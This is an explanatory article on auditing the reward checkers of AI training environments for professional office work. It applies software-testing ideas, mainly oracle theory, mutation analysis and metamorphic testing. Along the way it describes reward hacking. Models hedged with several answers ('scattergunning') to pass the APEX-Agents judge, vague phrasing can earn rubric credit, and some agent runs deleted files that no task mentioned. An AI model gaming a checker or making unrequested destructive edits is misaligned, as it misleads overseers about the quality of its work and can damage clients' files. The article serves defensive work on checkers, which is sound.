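# Testing the reward checkers of AI training environments for legal, financial and consulting work

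## Training environments for professional tasks and the checkers that grade them

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The companies that build large language models first applied it widely to mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. They now also apply it to office work, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet, reviewing a contract or estimating the size of a market for a client. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, found that business workflows were one of the main areas of growth.

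The *environment* is a simulated workplace made up of files, applications and tools. The *task* is a request set inside it, and the *deliverable* is whatever the attempt produces, such as a memo, spreadsheet, slide deck, message or changed record. The *checker* is the program or model that scores the attempt (many authors write "grader" or "verifier"). Its score is the *reward*, and the model in training is the *policy*. One environment can hold many tasks, and AI agents now build both. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes agents that plan an office's files and databases, write tasks to suit them and refine the scoring criteria over several rounds. This pipeline produces thousands of environments, far more than any expert could read closely.

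### How scores become behaviour

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical round of training, in which the trainer draws 256 tasks, has the policy attempt each one eight times, runs the checker on every attempt, compares the eight scores for each task, and adjusts the policy. Real runs are similar. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write training tasks, used sixteen attempts per task when it trained a large open model on 1,928 tasks in consulting, investment banking and corporate law. According to Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), the share of separate test tasks that the model passed on a single try rose from 16.11% to 27.29%.

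The comparison step matters most for what follows. Under the common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), attempt *i* with reward *r* gets an "advantage" relative to the other attempts at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The update makes the words and actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the checker and get a reward of 1, and the other six fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

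This calculation doesn't account for whether the work was good. A *false positive* is a checker's acceptance of wrong work, and a *false negative* is its rejection of correct work. If one of the two passing attempts above is a false positive, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one. If it is the only attempt to pass, it gets +2.65, so false positives have the strongest effect on tasks where the policy rarely succeeds. A false negative in the example above gives correct work −0.58, which makes such work less likely.

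Small checker error rates do more harm on hard tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2 or 3% of the time before using that task for training. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, and the checker accepts all of the correct work and 2% of the incorrect work, about half of the work it rewards is wrong.

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward without doing the task as intended. The environment builders in those interviews treated resistance to it as the most important sign of quality. A model can reward hack without intending to. If one of its attempts happens to use phrasing or a shortcut that the checker accepts, the training update makes the model more likely to use it again.

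### Kinds of checker

The simplest checker compares a figure with a stored one. Barber and Denain give the example of a simulated financial data terminal, where the task is to find the five-year growth rates of some companies and the checker tests whether the returned numbers match. Checkers often accept any figure within a range. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) includes a full set of criteria for a buyout model, one of which requires an annual return to investors of 29.79% and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a study that trained one model on five expert-built datasets, the answers to questions about professional charts are often ranges too. A range allows for rounding, but because the checker doesn't examine the method, a wrong method passes if its result happens to fall within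 the range.

When a task requires an agent to change something rather than report something, a program can inspect the application's saved state afterwards. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists one such test, τ³-Banking, from the company Sierra. The test has 97 customer-support tasks at a simulated financial firm, and its checker inspects the back-end records to see, for instance, whether the agent resolved the dispute. The agent gets no credit for a well-written message to the customer if the record is wrong. However, such a program inspects only the fields its author thought to include.

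Memos, financial models and slide decks can rarely be graded by checking a field in a database. Builders instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one task that can each be marked as met or unmet, and use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the work and marks each criterion. Judges vary a good deal in how much of the work they can read. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs. A judge built with the AutoRubric software receives the full log of the agent's actions but cannot open the files the agent made. Mercor's grading system, Archipelago, compares the file system before and after the attempt, extracts the content of the changed documents, and passes the result to the judge.

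In their own system, Gandalf, the judge is also an agent. It works on a copy of the finished workspace, opens spreadsheets and slides in their native formats, runs code on them if needed, and cannot alter the originals. It can therefore read the formula in a spreadsheet cell, whereas extracted text may contain only the resulting number.

A judge that opens files is slower, which matters in training because the checker runs after every attempt. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) trained a small model on office deliverables with rubric scores. It used a model judge without tools for the reward because a judge with tools was too inefficient during training. So even when a checker is good enough for a published benchmark, training may use a different one.

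### From criteria to a reward

A judge's verdicts still have to become one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the weighted form. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, positive for something the work should contain and negative for something it should avoid, and the judge returns *g* = 1 if the criterion holds and *g* = 0 if it doesn't. Then

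$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. An invented example is a note advising a client on leaving an office lease early, graded on four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Note A | Blank page |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the tenant may leave on 90 days' written notice | 5 | met | unmet |
| States that leaving early costs three months' rent | 3 | unmet | unmet |
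| Cites the clause on notice | 1 | met | unmet |
| States that the landlord must consent (wrong under this lease) | −3 | unmet | unmet |
| **Reward** | | **0.75** | **0.25** |

Note A earns 5 + 1 points for the criteria it meets and 3 for avoiding the error, for a total of 9 out of 12. The blank page also avoids the error, so it gets 3 points, a quarter of the full reward. If Note A included the sentence "early termination may have cost implications", and the judge counted that as stating the fee, the reward would rise from 0.75 to 1.00. If this note were then grouped with otherwise identical ones that lack the sentence, the update would favour the vague sentence.

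Many benchmarks pass a task only if the attempt meets every criterion. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), which scores agents inside a simulated company, reports its pass rates that way but also uses the rubric to compute rewards. Trainers have a strong reason to reward the fraction of criteria met instead. When Surge AI, a supplier of training data, first trained with pass-or-fail rewards, only 16.8% of tasks yielded any reward in four attempts by a mid-sized open model. When it switched to rewarding the fraction, 82.7% did.

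Scoring an attempt by the fraction of criteria it satisfies gives more signal than the all-or-nothing rule, but it also gives loosely judged criteria more influence. Such a criterion affects every attempt's score, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule it matters only when the attempt satisfies all the others.

### APEX-Agents, a concrete case

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Mercor published in January 2026. Teams of practising professionals took roles such as partner or associate and spent five to ten days carrying out an invented client project. The emails, spreadsheets and decks they produced became a "world". The benchmark has 33 worlds (10 in investment banking, 11 in management consulting, 12 in corporate law), with 166 files each on average, and nine standard applications for the agent to use. The same professionals then wrote 480 tasks,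 160 per profession.

One of the shorter tasks is to calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of the company with the ticker KVUE to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts. The agent has to find both files and pick the right cell in each, but the checker receives only one number.

The 480 tasks have between one and ten criteria each, 4.06 on average, and 92 have just one. The criteria cover only what a complete answer must contain. For every task, an expert also wrote a *gold output*, a reference answer in the requested format, and graded it by hand against the rubric. Experts who had not helped write the tasks then worked through 96 of them from scratch. They found minor faults in the prompt, rubric or metadata of about one in ten. Mercor fixed these faults, then looked for similar ones in the remaining tasks.

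A language model judges each criterion separately. A helper model first picks out the item to grade, such as a message or an edited spreadsheet. The judge then receives the task prompt, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. In January's version, the judge agreed with expert labels on 98.5% of a test set. It never receives the agent's steps. Vidgen and colleagues consider this a safeguard, because the judge was also one of the models on the leaderboard and might have favoured its own style of work. But without the steps, the judge can't distinguish a guessed figure from a calculated one.

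The best score on the January leaderboard was 24.0% of tasks passed on one try, while Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 84.2% on Mercor's current list. Mercor changed both the tasks and the judge in September 2026, so not all of the increase comes from better models.

The new judge was introduced because Mercor found in July 2026 that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scattergunning". The criteria tested only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the output, so a model that did a calculation once with the median and once with the mean had two chances to pass, whereas a banker would have to choose one.

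The revised benchmark keeps 80 tasks per profession, warns models against hedging, and uses a judge that gives hedged items zero. This stricter judge produces more false negatives than a simpler grader (8.0% compared with 5.3%). The hedging occurred on a leaderboard, where scores are not used to update models. Training under the original rules would have repeatedly rewarded a model for hedging.

### Why this is harder than checking code

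Bencheck and colleagues liken rubric criteria to the unit tests that programmers write, but the comparison holds only in part. A unit test runs the program and checks what it does, whereas a legal memo can't be run, so a person or a model has to read it and judge it. In the programming portion of the Nemotron study, an attempt earns its reward only if every hidden test passes in a fresh copy of the system, and no model has to read and judge the work. A researcher did tell Barber and Denain, however, that many solutions to a coding task can pass the same tests while some are much better engineered.

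Professional questions often have several good answers. Two competent consultants may recommend different markets to the same client, both with good reasons, but a gold output records only one recommendation. APEX-Agents avoids this problem by choosing questions with a definite answer. Of its original 480 tasks, 422 ask only for a message and 58 ask for a file. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but the results describe professional work that is easier to check, and they may overstate how well checkers work on the rest.

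Dücker and colleagues sorted 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks into nine kinds by the check each required. Six of the nine depend on things that converting a file to text or an image can destroy, such as formulas, layout and links between files. Checks of fonts, colours and layout made up 16.5% of the criteria. The sample is all banking, and a legal rubric would presumably depend less on formulas and more on wording.

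A bad conversion can also make a model look weak. In Mercor's training run, tasks that the checker graded by comparing files were much harder to learn than tasks with a written answer, until Mercor replaced the tool that extracted the differences.

Office work often depends on conventions that the instructions don't state, such as which sign an outflow takes or whether the firm values companies on the median or the mean multiple. A checker will reject sound work if it assumes a different convention, and will accept work that a partner would send back if it assumes none. Bennett and colleagues therefore put the conventions in emails, spreadsheets and documents inside each world, where a careful agent can find them. Two strong models, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, searched the communications in only about 15% of their runs.

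A model can also do harm that nobody thought to forbid. In the January trials, 36 of 30,720 runs deleted files, though no task had asked for a deletion. A rubric that lists only what the answer must contain can't penalize this. Even if the log of changes shows the deletion, the judge still rules only on the one criterion it has. Benchmarks built from real code repositories catch some unforeseen damage by rerunning tests that passed before the model's edit and should still pass after it, but a folder of deal documents comes with no such tests.

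Before release, Mercor tested its finished checker on known work by running the January judge over all 480 gold outputs, and the judge marked every criterion correctly. This tests for false negatives, using one correct output per task, but not for false positives, because a checker that accepted everything would also have passed. Training would eventually reveal the false positives, but by then the policy would have learned to exploit them. The builder already has the task, the files, a correct deliverable and the checker, and can submit any work to the checker, good or bad, for the price of running it. What can the builder learn about the checker this way before training?

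## The oracle problem and what it means for a checker to be right

A builder can't tell whether a checker's verdict on a memo is right without already knowing whether the memo is good. Software testers have the same difficulty. They can generate millions of inputs, but someone or something has to decide whether each output is correct. Testers call whatever makes that decision a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of obtaining a reliable one is the *oracle problem*.

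Elaine Weyuker gave the classic statement of the problem in a 1982 article on "non-testable" programs. She included programs written to find an answer nobody has yet, which leaves nothing to compare their output with, and programs whose correct output somebody could work out, but only with impractical effort. Much professional work resembles the second kind. For example, checking a valuation model properly can take an analyst nearly as long as building one.

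### Where a verdict comes from

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts oracles by the source of their information. It appeared in 2015, before anyone trained models on office work, but most of today's checkers fit its categories.

| Kind of oracle | Source of the verdict | Closest checker for professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of what the system must do | A program that tests fields in a saved record |
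| Derived | Documents, earlier versions, independent versions or related runs | A comparison with a second expert's answer; a rubric in plain language |
| Implicit | Faults that are wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash | A test that a spreadsheet opens and shows no error values |
| Human | A person's judgment | An expert who marks the deliverable |

Rubrics don't fit neatly into this classification. Rubric writers intend them as specifications, but Barr and colleagues classify plain-language documents as derived oracles, because such texts tend to be partial and ambiguous and somebody has to interpret them. In most professional environments, an LLM judge does this in place of the human oracle. A human expert also knows the norms and unwritten expectations of the trade, whereas the judge has only its training and whatever the builder puts in the prompt.

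An LLM judge may also give different verdicts on the same memo. The survey allows for this with a *probabilistic* oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. If such an oracle is right noticeably more than half the time on a given piece of work, a tester can become as confident as necessary by asking it repeatedly. Suppose a judge accepts a certain sound memo 70% of the time, independently on each try. A majority vote of nine tries accepts it 90% of the time. Repetition reduces random error in this way, but it makes systematic error worse. If the judge has a 70% chance of accepting a certain bad memo, the same vote accepts that memo 90% of the time.

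Barr and colleagues counted 694 publications on oracles up to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with specified oracles and only 56 with what to do when no automatic oracle exists, as is the case for most memos and slide decks.

### Sound and complete checkers

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) sets out how a testing oracle *o* relates to a program *p*, a test *t* and a specification *s*. The specification is the true requirement, which may differ from any document written to state it. In a training environment, *p* is the policy (or, since its attempts vary, one attempt), *t* is the task with its starting files, *o* is the checker, and *s* is what a competent client or partner would want from the work. The rubric is part of *o*, and it may fail to capture *s*.

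Write *corr*(*t*, *p*, *s*) when the result really is correct, and *o*(*t*, *p*) when the oracle accepts it. Then the oracle is

$$\text{complete if}\quad corr(t,p,s) \Rightarrow o(t,p), \qquad \text{sound if}\quad o(t,p) \Rightarrow corr(t,p,s).$$

A checker is complete if it accepts all correct work (no false negatives) and sound if it accepts only correct work (no false positives). Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. An earlier theory of testing, by John Gourlay, required only that correct programs pass, and Staats and colleagues point out that an oracle that accepts every program meets that requirement. Mercor's test of its judge on 480 gold outputs has the same gap, because a judge that accepts everything would pass it.

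Excess precision is a common cause of incompleteness. Staats and colleagues give the example of an oracle that rejects 1.3334 because it isn't exactly 1⅓, although the application doesn't need that accuracy. Unsoundness usually comes from faults in parts of the program's state that the oracle doesn't check. Staats and colleagues call the part it does check its *oracle data*.

These terms mean different things in different fields. Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness as above, but specialists in conformance testing call a test suite sound when every correct program passes it, which is *completeness* here. A "false positive" here means accepting wrong work, but some testing researchers count an alarm as the positive result, so they use the term for rejecting right work. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, avoids the confusion by using the terms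 *miss* (accepting wrong work) and *false alarm* (rejecting right work). Kaner also defines an oracle more loosely, as a tool that helps someone decide whether a program passed, which is a fair description of an LLM judge.

### What the checker can see

Staats and colleagues use a short program to show how much depends on which variables the oracle reads. The program should output the number it received one step earlier, but an error doubles that number. The error first affects an intermediate variable and reaches the output only at the next step. If a tester runs each of the 100 permitted inputs for one step, an oracle that reads only the output never detects the error, while an oracle that also reads the intermediate variable always does. With a single random test of two steps, the output-only oracle detects the error 99% of the time.

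An error in a spreadsheet can stay hidden in the same way. If the cell for long-run growth is wrong but affects revenue only from year two, a checker that tests only year-one revenue will accept the model every time. The builder can fix this by having the checker read the growth cell, or by changing the task to require the year-three figure. Changing the task may take less work than building a better judge.

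They also define one complete oracle as at least as *powerful* as another if, on a given set of tests, every result the first accepts also passes the second. Adding assertions to an oracle therefore never makes it less powerful. The same is true of adding criteria to a rubric that requires all of them to be met, provided the new criteria are right. There is no such guarantee when the reward is the fraction of criteria met. For example, an attempt that meets one of two criteria scores 0.50, and adding a third criterion that almost any attempt meets would raise its score to 0.67.

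An oracle's power also depends on the tests. In another of their examples, two oracles each watch a different variable, and the input determines which is more powerful. Similarly, a judge that reads formulas could be more powerful than one that reads prose closely on a banking task but less powerful on a legal one, so a ranking of checkers from one profession may not hold in another.

### What must change and what must not

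Suppose a client asks an agent to make one change to a supply agreement, extending the notice period in clause 14 from 30 days to 60. The agent does so, but it also rewrites clause 9 in a way that removes the cap on the supplier's liability. The contract still gets full marks under a rubric whose only criterion is "clause 14 provides for 60 days' notice".

A task's *postcondition* is what must be true when the work is done, in this case that clause 14 says 60 days. Its *frame condition* is what must stay the same, in this case every other clause. Both terms come from program specification. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) applied them to checkers that inspect saved records, and found checkers that tested the postcondition well but the frame condition poorly.

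Frame conditions are hard to write because the list of things that should not change has no natural end. Abrich traces this difficulty, called the *frame problem*, to work by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969 and by Borgida and colleagues on program specifications in 1995. To prove formally that one person could telephone another, McCarthy and Hayes had to assume that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A proof involving *n* possible actions and *m* facts about the world might need *n* × *m* such assumptions, so ten kinds of edit to a 200-clause contract might need 2,000.

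One remedy for the frame problem is to list what each action changes and presume that everything else stays the same. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts how Raymond Reiter proposed a formal default for this in 1980. It remained suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it. The problem was still open in program verification when Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, ranked it among the field's most vexing and proposed inferring frame conditions automatically from ordinary postconditions.

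A builder can borrow the idea by rejecting any change that the task didn't ask for. For the supply agreement, a program could compare the two versions clause by clause and reject any difference outside clause 14. That would catch the missing liability cap, but it would also reject good work if clause 22 repeats the notice period and a careful lawyer updates it to match. The frame condition therefore has to allow changes that follow from the requested one, and someone who knows contracts has to identify them. This is easier with databases, where Abrich could ignore declared fields that have no bearing on the task, such as record numbers and timestamps.

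For a memo written from scratch, the frame condition rules out unrequested changes outside the memo, such as altering the source files or emailing the client. It can't be used to determine whether the memo itself contains too much.

### Testing the oracle

If oracles can be wrong in both directions, a tester should look for both errors. *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that does this for assertions, which are conditions written into a program that should hold whenever it runs. The method dates from 2016.

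To find false alarms, the tool searches for an input that makes the assertion fail even though the program behaves correctly. One example subtracts *y* from *x* and asserts that the result differs from *x*. The tool finds the input *y* = 0, which makes the assertion fail even though the subtraction is correct.

To find misses, it plants a small error in the program and looks for an input on which the error changes a variable but the assertion still holds. For example, the assertion for a function that returns the larger of two numbers might require only that the result be at least as large as each of them. Given −1 and −110, a planted error makes the function return 1 instead of −1, and the assertion still holds. To catch this error, the assertion should also require that the result equal one of the inputs. Many rubrics have the same weakness, because they state something that is true of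 the right answer but also of many wrong ones.

A person then repairs the assertion and runs the tool again. In the first trials, the share of planted errors that the assertions caught rose from 50.1% to 98.4%, typically after one to three rounds. An author who knew the tool well did the repairs, so the figure shows what the method can achieve with an experienced user.

Jahangirova and colleagues asked 33 master's students and six professional developers to say, without a tool, whether assertions gave false alarms, missed errors or did neither. They were right 29% of the time, when random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%. They could also answer "I don't know", and did so in 22% of cases. The professionals were right 48% of the time. In a separate study with 29 other participants, 33% of the repairs made with the tool were fully correct, compared with 21% of those made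 without it.

These were Java assertions in unfamiliar code, and an experienced lawyer reviewing a legal rubric may well do better. Still, the result is evidence against relying only on a careful read-through to test a rubric. Agreeing with a criterion is much easier than thinking of the wrong answers that would satisfy it.

### The regress, and ways to stop it

When an assertion fails, the assertion may be wrong, or it may have caught a real bug. The tool can't always determine which, so someone who knows what the program is supposed to do has to decide.

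Auditing a checker also requires an oracle. To show that a checker wrongly accepted a memo, an auditor needs a verdict on the memo from another source. That source is a second oracle, which can also be wrong, and checking it would take a third. Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness against a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but they concede that nobody can know it outside trivial cases. In practice, an auditor stops the regress by accepting an assumption that is easier to defend than the checker's verdict.

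An auditor who deletes the liability cap from a correct contract only has to confirm that the cap is gone and that nobody asked for its removal, rather than judge the whole contract again. Abrich used this approach with saved records, adding a separate check that read the application's state before the checker ran. The approach assumes that the starting work was correct, that the edit did damage, and that the separate check can detect the damage. In one of the two benchmarks, the separate check counted the rows that each run added, changed or removed but didn't compare their values, so Abrich couldn't confirm cases where the checker accepted an edited run whose counts matched those of the correct run.

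Davis and Weyuker proposed testing a program by running an independently written version, which they called a pseudo-oracle, on the same input and comparing the outputs. *Differential testing* looks for inputs on which two such versions disagree. With more than two versions, a tester can take a vote. A checker can be tested similarly by having two different judges mark the same deliverables and sending the disagreements to an expert. If the criterion has a definite answer, a disagreement proves that one judge is wrong but doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both judges may make the same mistake. Suppose each accepts a certain kind of bad memo 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both accept it 1% of the time, but if the same phrasing misleads both, the figure can be as high as 10%. The errors of language models trained on similar text are unlikely to be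 fully independent.

Comparing two *solutions* is riskier than comparing two verdicts, because two good answers to a professional question can differ.

**Expert labels.** An auditor can ask a professional to mark the work and treat the answer as final. This assumes that the expert sees everything relevant, takes enough time and would give the same answer next week. It is also expensive, which is why builders automated the checker. Barr and colleagues observe that one could define human oracles as correct, but correctness would then be a subjective assessment. That definition removes the need to check the expert's answer when there is one expert, but when two partners at a law firm disagree, the auditor has to decide whose standard the checker is meant to enforce.

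Sometimes a tester knows how two results should relate without knowing either one. For any number *a*, e^*a* × e^−*a* = 1, so if a program computes exponentials, its results for *a* and −*a* must multiply to 1, up to rounding. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. A checker's score should stay the same if the auditor changes only the client's name throughout a memo and its source files. If the score changes, at least one of the two scores is wrong.

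The weak point is the assumption that the change was harmless. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) reports about 560,000 tests of this kind on three language models doing ordinary language tasks. When the researchers examined 937 apparent violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. Some paraphrases had altered the meaning, and some pairs of answers differed in wording but were both acceptable. The researchers compared answers using a similarity score, which, as Terragni notes, in effect became part of the oracle. A checker that returns "met" or "not met" is easier to test in this respect, since comparing two verdicts takes no judgment. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a checker that accepts everything never changes its verdict.

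The narrow check seems the best starting point for planted errors because it relies on few assumptions, and an auditor can examine them one at a time. However, it covers only errors that somebody thought to plant. Differential testing and checks on relations between outputs can reveal unexpected problems, but an expert has to sort out what they find.

### What a finite audit can establish

Soundness is a claim about every possible attempt, so a single wrong deliverable that the checker accepts refutes it, and no number of correct rejections can prove it. Jahangirova and colleagues' tool has the same limit. By default it spends 60 seconds searching for false alarms and 120 seconds searching for misses, and a search that finds nothing may have been too short.

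Random sampling can at least bound the error rate. A checker with a false positive rate of *q* rejects all of *n* randomly drawn wrong deliverables with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. For *n* = 100, this probability falls to 5% when *q* is about 3%, so if the checker rejects all 100, a builder can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Even a rate of 2% does serious harm on hard tasks, and ruling it out with the same confidence takes about 150 rejections without a mistake.

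Even this bound holds only for wrong work drawn at random from what the policy produces. Errors that an auditor invents are not such a sample, so the share of them that a checker catches does not directly estimate its error rate in training. A sample from the policy is better, but it goes out of date because training makes the policy more likely to produce errors that the checker accepts.

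## How mutation analysis and metamorphic testing work

Software testers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s to find out what their tests miss, though this doesn't give an error rate. The method, called *mutation analysis*, began with a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) gave the main argument for it, which is that tests that uncover simple errors in a program often uncover much more complex ones too. *Metamorphic testing*, which dates from 1998, instead uses metamorphic relations, which are expected relationships between a program's outputs for related inputs. A builder can apply both methods to a checker before training, though some of their assumptions fit checkers less well than they fit programs.

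### The classical procedure

*An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) describes the standard steps. The tester first checks that the program passes all its tests, and repairs it if it doesn't. A tool then makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a "less than" sign turned into "greater than", or a deleted line. Each copy is a *mutant*, and the rule that produces a given type of change is a *mutation operator*. The tool runs the tests on every mutant. If any test gives a different result than it gave on the original program, the tests have *killed* that mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives, and the tester looks for a new test that would kill it.

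Suppose a billing program calculates a refund, then returns 0 if the refund is less than 0 and returns the refund otherwise.

| Version of the rule | Refund of 50 | Refund of −20 | Refund of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| "Less than" becomes "greater than" | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Rule deleted | 50 | −20 | 0 |
| "Less than" becomes "less than or equal to" | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who tries only a refund of 50 kills the "greater than" mutant but not the one with the rule deleted. Adding a test with −20 kills that one too. No test can kill the last mutant, because replacing zero with zero changes nothing. It is an *equivalent mutant*, a copy that differs in its text but always gives the same output as the original. The *mutation score* leaves such mutants out:

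$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants made} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

The single test with 50 scores 1/(3 − 1), or 50%, and the two tests together score 100%.

A large program can have a huge number of mutants, and running the tests on all of them takes a lot of computing. Jia and Harman cite experiments in which a random tenth of the mutants was only 16% less effective than the full set. An auditor who pays for an LLM judge call for each mutant can reasonably start with a sample.

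### Why no tool can recognise every equivalent mutant

No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant. For example, if a program runs a calculation and then prints "done", a mutant that prints "finished" instead is equivalent only if the calculation never ends, because then neither word appears. A tool that recognised every equivalent mutant could therefore determine whether any given calculation ever ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

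Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) concluded in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that, for ordinary programming languages, no method can automatically generate tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant. If one existed, anyone could decide whether a mutant is equivalent to the program by running the generated tests on both and comparing the results, but no general procedure can decide equivalence. In practice, people inspect the surviving mutants by hand.

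A memo doesn't run, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but deciding whether a change to it matters takes professional judgment. Many lawyers consider replacing "shall" with "will" in a contract a *harmless edit*, while others would object. These decisions affect the score. If a checker rejects 60 of 80 mutants and the auditor classifies 10 of the 20 survivors as harmless, the score is 60/70, or 86%. If only five of them are harmless, the score should be 60/75, or 80%, and the auditor has overlooked five holes in the checker.

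### Mutating the deliverable

The most direct way to apply mutation analysis to a reward checker is to treat a correct deliverable as the program and the checker as its test suite. The auditor edits this reference solution and submits each edited copy to the checker. Abrich did this with correct runs in office software, and *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did it with written answers and rubrics.

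Suppose a consulting task asks for the size of a country's market for maintaining dental chairs. The client's register lists 11,940 clinics. The reference solution is a short note saying that about 12,000 clinics with three chairs each, at $2,000 per chair a year, make a national market of $72 million a year, according to the client's register. The checker requires three things:

- a total between $71 million and $73 million
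- a number of clinics between 11,900 and 12,100
- a mention of the register

The auditor makes seven mutants, recalculating the total whenever an input changes.

| Edit to the note | Total in the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Four chairs per clinic | $96 million | rejected |
| $1,500 per chair | $54 million | rejected |
| 21,000 clinics | $126 million | rejected |
| Register not mentioned | $72 million | rejected |
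| Total described as monthly | $72 million | accepted |
| Market described as the capital's, not the country's | $72 million | accepted |
| "$72 million" written as "$72,000,000" | $72,000,000 | accepted |

The last edit is harmless, so the mutation score excludes it and is 4/(7 − 1), or 67%. The two wrong mutants that survive do so because no criterion covers the period or the region, and the builder needs to fix both gaps.

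Harmless edits are more useful here than equivalent mutants are in ordinary software testing, because a checker can reject a harmless edit, while no test can kill an equivalent mutant. If this checker searched for the exact text "$72 million", it would reject the note with "$72,000,000", which is a false negative. The auditor should therefore run the harmless edits too and report their results separately. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of this kind, with both harmless format changes and wrong outputs.

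A rejection is harder to define when the reward is a fraction. Yang and colleagues count a planted defect as detected if either the total score or the score on any one criterion falls by a set amount. They score each apparent miss three times and take a majority vote, because judges' scores vary. A fall on one criterion shows that the rubric covers the defect, but training uses only the total. A bad deliverable that loses 0.02 of its reward may still outscore most of the policy's other attempts, so a builder should also look at how far the total falls.

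### Mutating the checker

An auditor can also treat the checker as the program and the audit's collection of deliverables as the test suite. The auditor drops a criterion from the checker or loosens a tolerance, then checks whether any deliverable's verdict changes. If none does, the audit would have missed that weakness if it had been in the original checker.

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) distinguishes changing a checker's input from changing the checker itself. Several earlier studies changed the input, including one that ran 20,303 mutants against nine detectors of misused cryptography. This paper instead mutates the statements in a verifier that reject a bundle of evidence.

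In the dental example, suppose the audit's test cases are the reference note and the four notes the checker rejected. The auditor makes five altered versions of the checker.

| Change to the checker | Test cases whose verdict changes |
|---|---|
| Drop the criterion on the total | the notes with four chairs and with $1,500 |
| Drop the criterion on the number of clinics | none |
| Drop the criterion on the register | the note that doesn't mention it |
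| Widen the accepted total to $60–84 million | none |
| Accept only a total of exactly $72 million | none |

The test cases reveal two of the five changes, a score of 40%. Dropping the clinic criterion has no effect because the note with 21,000 clinics also has the wrong total, so the checker still rejects it. Three more notes fill the gaps:

- A note with 21,000 clinics but an unchanged total of $72 million reveals the missing clinic criterion.
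- A note with $2,200 per chair, and so a total of $79.2 million, reveals the wider range.
- A correct note that uses the register's exact 11,940 clinics, and so reaches $71.64 million, reveals the range that is too strict.

Equivalent mutants occur here too. Raising the upper limit on clinics from 12,100 to 12,100.5 makes no difference, because clinics come in whole numbers.

The score is now 100%, yet the original checker still accepts a monthly total. The checker has no criterion for the period, so the auditor could not remove one when mutating it. Only mutating the deliverable can find a requirement that the rubric's author forgot. Mutating the checker measures how good the audit is, which is still worth doing if the builder plans to keep the test cases and rerun them whenever someone edits the rubric or replaces the judge model.

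### Do small errors stand in for real ones?

Nobody can plant every possible error, so mutation analysis depends on two assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write programs that are correct or close to correct. The *coupling effect* is that tests that catch all the simple errors also catch the complex ones.

Budd and colleagues show how tests can prove a program correct under the first assumption. Let *P* be the program and *f* the function it should compute. Suppose *P* gives the right answer on every test, and every program close to *P* that isn't equivalent to it gives a different answer from *P* on at least one test. By the first assumption, either *P* or some program *Q* close to it is correct. If *Q* is correct, it agrees with *f*, and therefore with *P*, on every test. It must then be equivalent to *P*, so *P* is correct too. Because of the coupling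 effect, the tester can check only the programs that differ from *P* by a single change, instead of every program close to it.

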